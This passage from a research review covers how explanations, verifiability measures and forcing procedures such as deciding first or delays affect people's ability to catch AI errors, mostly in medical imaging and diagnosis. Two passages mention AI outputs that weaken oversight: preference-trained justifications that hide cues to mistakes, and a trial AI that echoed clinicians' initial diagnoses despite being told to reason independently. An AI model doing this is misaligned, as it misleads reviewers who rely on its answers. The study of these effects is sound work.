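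On the test portion of those questions, people alone were right 28.4% of the time, the model alone 37.7%, and people who saw the two answers 38.3%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the latter increase was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the overall gain therefore came from people adopting right answers. Even so, the format did better than most written explanations, since wrong answers did not make people less accurate than they were unaided. No group saw a single answer without an explanation, so the effect of the explanations themselves is unknown.

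Reviewers' own knowledge also limits how much any explanation format can help. On the wider set of questions, the model was wrong 31.1% of the time, and people knew the right answer to fewer than three in ten of the questions it got wrong (8.9% of all questions). An explanation might still help them reject a wrong answer, but they often wouldn't know the right one.

#### Splitting the question

The same researchers also tried having people answer only the parts of a question that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. The model divided each question into smaller ones, answered them all and rated its confidence in each answer. Participants saw the whole breakdown and supplied their own answers wherever the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

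This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages of text, 18 points on very difficult expert questions and 10 points on factual questions that call for a search. It made no difference on any of the three sets of questions about deception. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues think the breakdown covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. People could check those parts easily, but they had no bearing on the answer, so the explanation failed the second half of the condition.

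The gains are less certain than they look. The researchers used the least confident tenth of each set, so the 25-point and 10-point gains come from at most about 30 questions each, and the 18-point gain from about 15. The headline results also combine questions the model would have got right with those it would have got wrong, so they do not show how many errors people caught.

### Concepts that a reviewer can correct

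Something like subtask review could work for medical images if the model reported the features it detected before giving a diagnosis. Concept bottleneck models do this by first predicting named features, such as "plaque" or "scale" in a photograph of skin, and then predicting the diagnosis from those features alone. A reviewer can correct a feature with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changes.

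Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models on two groups of people. In the first group, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each labelled ten photographs of either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. All 12 had concepts and sliders, and some also had heatmaps. Accuracy was 81.7% in one arm and 75% in the other. The difference was not significant, and amounts to four diagnoses if the arms were equal in size. Because nobody worked without an explanation, the study can't show whether the concepts helped. Seven of the 12 used the sliders, and 14 of their 93 adjustments changed the model's label.

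In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Some had an accurate model, and others had one that the researchers had made less accurate on ordinary cards by training it on cards with differently styled aces and sevens. The concepts included the total value of the player's hand. This comes close to meeting the condition, because a player who adds up the cards and gets a different total has good reason to doubt the suggested move.

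Concept explanations led people to agree with the model more but did not significantly raise accuracy. Players made 65.4% of their slider changes on the weaker model, which suggests that some of them noticed its mistakes. However, the 104 people were split into eight groups of about 13, so a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected. Furby and colleagues also found that using the sliders often increased trust in the model, and this trust was sometimes misplaced.

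### Do more faithful explanations help?

Developers often try to improve explanations by making them more faithful to how the model reached its answer. Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent to people) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal). An explanation can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, Chapagai and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps passed a faithfulness test but did little to expose errors.

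*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an explanation's faithfulness by itself helps people. In the study, 200 people saw artificial graphs of values over time, each with a highlight that supposedly marked the part a simulated AI had used to sort the graph into class A or class B. Depending on the group, the highlight overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part the AI had really used. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 more.

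People predicted the AI's output less accurately when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. Accuracy did not drop further from 70% to 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted the output well above chance. Some who predicted it accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

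This experiment tests whether people understand the AI, not whether they can tell when it is wrong. Understanding may still help people catch errors. For example, a radiologist who knows that a tool reacts to any thin line near the top of the lung can be wary of skin folds. But a modest improvement in a faithfulness score may make no difference to her. Baer and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between such scores and how well people and an AI classified images together.

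### Scoring justifications by the errors they expose

If faithfulness is a poor guide to whether explanations help, developers need another measure. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose error verifiability, a measure of how well a language model's justifications help a reader judge whether its answers are right.

A reader first judges whether an answer is correct, seeing only the question and the answer. The answer then falls into one of four groups, depending on her judgement and whether the answer is actually correct. The table shows what a good justification would do in each group.

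| | She misjudges the answer alone | She judges the answer correctly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | Expose the error she missed | Avoid talking her into accepting it |
| Answer is right | Persuade her that it is right | Avoid raising false doubts |

The score for each group is the share of answers that a reader judges correctly with the justification, and the overall score is the average of the four:

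verifiability = (missed errors + caught errors + doubted right answers + trusted right answers) / 4

Weighting the four scores equally stops a usually accurate model from inflating the result. If a model is right 90% of the time and a reader accepts every answer, her accuracy is 90%, but her four scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. A reader who ignores the justifications and sticks to her first judgements scores 0, 1, 0 and 1, which also average 0.5. Prior-driven errors will tend to fall in the top left of the table, where the answer alone looked right to the reader, and that cell gets a quarter of the weight however rare those errors are.

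Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as readers, after comparing them with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-level maths problems. The models and students agreed with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call this high, though many would call it moderate. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four decisions, too few to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

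The main experiments used 200 questions from each of five test sets in mathematics and factual knowledge. Training made two models far more accurate, by up to 56 points on school word problems, but hardly changed verifiability. After the training step that teaches a model to write answers people prefer, one model's score on missed errors fell from 0.717 to 0.602. The researchers suggest that the more fluent writing removes cues a reader could use to spot mistakes.

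Among seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest verifiability, mainly because readers were poor at judging their wrong answers. This may be partly a selection effect, since a strong model gets only the harder questions wrong, and errors on hard questions are harder for any reader to spot. Sorting answers by the reader's first judgement only partly corrects for this.

Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not raise verifiability, and neither did matching the wording to the model's confidence. Two methods did:

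- For mathematics, "reflect-and-rephrase" compares the answer with others that the model gives to the same question and brings any inconsistencies into the justification.
- For factual questions, "oracle-rephrase" uses outside fact-checking to add information that the model does not have.

Both methods check the answer before the reader sees it, as the maze software did. Their success supports the idea that a justification needs new information to expose an error, and that better prose is not enough. A developer could also show the reader the result of the check directly. Zhu and colleagues tested these methods on their language-model readers, so the improvement has yet to be confirmed in people. Another approach, which they credit to Kirchner and colleagues among others, trains a model to write reasoning that a checker can follow, and the benefit carries over to human readers.

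### The formats side by side

The table includes the main formats from the medical experiments for comparison.

| Format | Task and reviewers | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Medical images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red line along the path | Hard mazes, 170 online workers | Accepted much less often | No separate figure, but overall accuracy rose | No |
| Line that turns blue at the error | Hard mazes, 15 online workers | None accepted | No separate figure | No |
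| Written directions | Mazes, 340 online workers | No change | No separate figure | No |
| Highlighted words | Biographies, 200 online workers | Accepted less often on easy cases only | Not analysed | No |
| Arguments for and against | Factual claims, 80 crowd workers | Accepted less often than with one-sided arguments | Overall, no better than a search engine | No |
| Top two answers with reasons | Questions the AI was unsure of, online workers | No significant gain over working alone | 17.4 points more accurate than working alone | No |
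| Doubtful subtasks | Same questions | Not split; overall gains of 10 to 25 points on three sets, none on deception | Not split | No |
| Concepts with sliders | Blackjack, 104 lay people | Not split; no significant gain in accuracy | Not split | No |
| Concepts with sliders, some with heatmaps | Skin lesions, 12 dermatology staff | No group without explanations | No group without explanations | Yes |
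| Heatmap | Respiratory failure, 457 clinicians | No significant gain with biased models | Slight gain, possibly chance | Yes |
| Written explanation | Skin lesions, 623 lay people | Accepted more often | Accepted more often | Yes |
| Written explanation and heatmap | Chest X-rays, 85 clinicians | Accepted less often than with text alone | No significant gain overall | Yes |

The clear successes in the table came from tasks with mazes, easy biographies and factual claims, and none came from medical images. The closest clinical evidence is two small studies, included in Ud Din and colleagues' review, that found a benefit from formats designed to prevent overreliance.

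A format like the red line might work for some imaging findings. Radiologists often judge whether a heart is enlarged by dividing its width on the X-ray by the width of the chest, and they count a ratio above about one half as enlarged. A tool could draw both measurements on the image, and a radiologist could see in seconds whether the lines end at the edges of the heart and chest. If they don't, the measurements don't support the tool's answer. Pneumonia has no such measurement, because its appearance overlaps with that of other diseases. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few explanation techniques that take much less work to check than doing the task itself, and added, "Maybe we need to build some."

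## Does it help to make reviewers decide first or think harder?

Two lines drawn across an X-ray to measure the heart can expose a mistake only if the radiologist checks where they end. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely study each explanation this way. Instead, they form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. If so, the same explanation might work better under a procedure that makes people think before they accept an output. Medicine already uses some of these procedures, called cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor stops to reconsider.

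### Asking, deciding first and waiting

Buçinca and colleagues showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and in 75% of cases it was right about which ingredient to remove. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised on the plate and estimated how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A worker who compared the list with the photograph could therefore notice that, say, the rice was missing.

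Some workers saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others got the same explanation under one of three forcing procedures:

- They had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- They made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message told them the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis picked the right ingredient to remove. The researchers don't report the row for right suggestions, but it can be calculated from the two rows above it because a quarter of the meals came with wrong suggestions.

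| | No AI | Explanation at once | Explanation with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points, and the three procedures did not differ significantly from one another. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. That would explain why overall accuracy hardly moved, though a drop of that size could be chance. People also got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5), so forcing did more than make them suspicious of everything. On the full task, where people also had to choose the best replacement, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell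 only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

No group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the improvement may have come entirely from people relying more on their own first idea.

Buçinca and colleagues also split the participants by Need for Cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort, and concluded that forcing mainly helped those who scored high. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by similar amounts, 21 points among high scorers and 17 points among low scorers. High scorers gained more on the full task, going from 2% to 11%, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%.

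The high scorers gained at least as much as anyone, but they trusted the forcing designs less than the others and were less keen to use them. Low scorers rated both kinds of design about the same. Across all the designs, people handled wrong suggestions best with the ones they trusted and liked least.

### Intervening when trust is high

A procedure that people dislike might be easier to accept if it interrupted them only when they were likely to make a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this in *Adjust for Trust*, giving science questions to lay people and written cases to doctors. In every group, each person did 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

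Doctors' trust in the AI predicted both kinds of mistake. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

When trust was above 8, the researchers then showed the AI's answer with a counter-explanation, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. For example, a doctor might read that bronchitis was the likely diagnosis but that some symptoms could point elsewhere. At these moments, overreliance fell by 10% to 23% across two versions of the science task and the diagnosis task, and final accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19% to 36%, so the counter-explanations do not seem to have worked by making people reject correct advice as well.

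Showing counter-explanations on every problem worked less well. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust who always saw them did worse than those who never did. Showing supporting explanations only when trust was below 5 similarly reduced underreliance, but showing them all the time made the doctors less accurate.

The researchers also tried slowing people down, but only on the science questions. A 10-second pause between the AI's answer and the person's final decision reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, they instead showed a 10-second "AI is thinking" message before the answer, which made no clear difference.

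A final test used advice from a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group. When trust was high, overreliance was 56.4% without adaptation and 42.4% with it.

These results have some weaknesses. Each group had only 20 doctors. Trust also depends on what happened on earlier problems, including any explanations people saw, so the high-trust moments in two groups may not come from comparable people. And the researchers counted only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, which leaves out cases where prior expectations lead both to the same wrong answer.

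The method also requires knowing how much the reviewer trusts the tool. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session, but the best of their five methods had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. Their participants learned the right answer after every problem, whereas a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never learn the outcome.

### Bonuses, penalties and time limits

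If people accept wrong outputs because checking takes effort, a stronger incentive should make them check more. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus did reduce overreliance. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, got a different result with a task that is much harder to check. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people working alone get right about 55% of the time. Each worker decided, saw the AI's advice and decided again. The AI was wrong on half the reviews.

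Every worker judged some reviews under each of three payment schemes. The first paid 50 cents for each right answer, the second also took away 80 cents for each wrong one, and the third paid the 50 cents only for right answers given within 30 seconds. One group of workers saw no explanations, another saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third saw reasons written by ChatGPT.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. How often they kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong fell by 6% without explanations and 8% with ChatGPT's reasons, and did not change with highlighted words. These drops may be noise, since the payment scheme did not significantly predict this measure in the statistical models. Under the ordinary bonus, ChatGPT's reasons had helped people follow right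 advice and reject wrong advice, but the added pressure cancelled that benefit.

Time pressure did more harm. Workers had 30 seconds per review, about as long as they normally took, but used only about 20. Their overall accuracy fell, and those who had explanations became worse both at keeping their own correct answers and at adopting correct advice. One worker admitted to going along with the AI whenever the timer was running.

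A hotel review, unlike a maze, contains no visible proof of a mistake, so a worker who studies it for longer is still guessing. Many X-ray findings are easier to check than a hotel review but harder than a maze, and a radiologist with a long queue works in conditions closer to a timed task than to one with a bonus.

### Should the AI's answer come first?

Making people decide first is the easiest of Buçinca and colleagues' three procedures to build into medical software, but researchers disagree about whether it is a good idea. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology trial, whether participants decided before or after seeing the AI's answer made no measurable difference to their final accuracy, though they showed weak signs of deferring more when they saw the AI's answer first.

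In *Who Goes First* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. Eleven saw the AI's output along with each image. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing the output, and could then revise their reading. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle, but it gave no explanations.

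When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. The flag itself had a clear effect. Findings just below and just above the 60% cut-off for flagging should look about equally convincing on the image, but the estimated jump in the reporting rate at the cut-off was 24 percentage points when the AI came first and 11 when it came second. For findings that need immediate care, the order made almost no difference.

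The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements. Even when they had disagreed with the AI, they revised only about 5% of their judgements. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision, and regret a reversal more, even when it leads to a better result.

On findings where experts tend to agree, deciding first made the radiologists a little less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, they were right 66% of the time if they decided first and 62% if they did not, a gap within the margin of error for so few readers. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time if they decided first, compared with 96% otherwise. Their d′ was therefore about 2.0 in either order.

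The case for early advice comes mainly from research on software that reminds doctors of diagnoses to consider. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 general practitioners (GPs) questioned simulated patients by computer. One group had no support. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking any questions. The third gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of those they had not yet ruled out. The GPs were right 63% of the time without support, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the early list was significantly better than no support.

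These results conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, advice had more influence when it came early. But the GPs' early list always included the right diagnosis, so more influence could mostly do good. Fogliato and colleagues' AI was sometimes wrong, and its influence then did harm. The GPs' lists were also in random order and favoured no diagnosis, whereas a red triangle favours one answer. A language model's list may influence reviewers more as the triangle does, since radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked lists in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' experiment often accepted a wrong diagnosis at the top.

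The GP experiment is relevant to prior-driven errors. In each of the nine cases, a more common illness could explain some of the symptoms, such as a chest infection in a patient who had a blood clot in the lung. A doctor who decides first may settle on the common illness, and if the AI has made the same mistake, its agreement will reassure her. A list of possible diagnoses that includes the blood clot gives her a reason to ask about it before she decides. The list would have to come from something other than the model's best guess.

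The evidence that late suggestions do little is weaker. Kostopoulou and colleagues compared each list with no support but did not compare the two lists with each other, and their confidence intervals overlap. In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) tested software called Isabel with medical students and doctors at six Canadian medical schools. It made a correct diagnosis more likely whether they used it early or late. In an older study of Isabel, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, students and doctors who had already assessed a case added at least one important diagnosis after consulting the software in 12.5% of case episodes. These late suggestions may have had more effect than the AI's flags had on the veterinary radiologists because adding a possibility to a list is easier than giving up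 a conclusion.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that gave its opinion either before or after the clinician's, with 70 clinicians working on written cases. In both orders, the AI wrote a summary of where the two opinions agreed and differed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with the clinicians' usual resources. With so few clinicians, the three-point gap between the orders is too small to settle which is better.

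This trial also raised a problem with letting the AI go second. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, a later check of 58 cases found that the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, but only 3% when it went first. The AI had been told to reason independently. An AI that has seen the clinician's answer can repeat the clinician's mistake, so software that asks clinicians to decide first should hide their answers from the AI until it has given its own.

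### Time, lost right answers and dislike

Deciding first doesn't have to take longer. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists averaged about three minutes per image whether they decided first or saw the AI's advice first. A fixed delay takes more time, since 30 seconds on each of 100 X-rays comes to 50 minutes, although a radiologist could read the image while waiting.

A less visible drawback of forcing is that people may reject more correct outputs. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and the results of the meal experiment still hold, which they may well not. In 100 cases, forcing would add about one correct decision on the five wrong outputs and lose about five on the 95 right ones. The estimated loss is uncertain, but a loss of even one percentage point on the right outputs would cancel the gain in overall accuracy. Forcing could still be worthwhile if a missed error does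 far more harm than a needless rejection.

Clinicians also have to be willing to use the slower procedures outside an experiment. The veterinary radiologists who decided first rated the AI as less useful than the others did. Showing advice only on request avoids annoying clinicians, but they may never ask for it. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial in which junior doctors in children's clinics looked at Isabel's advice only about 2% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest procedures only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Software would have to pick out those cases in advance, perhaps from the AI's own uncertainty, so it could miss the prior-driven errors that a model makes with confidence.
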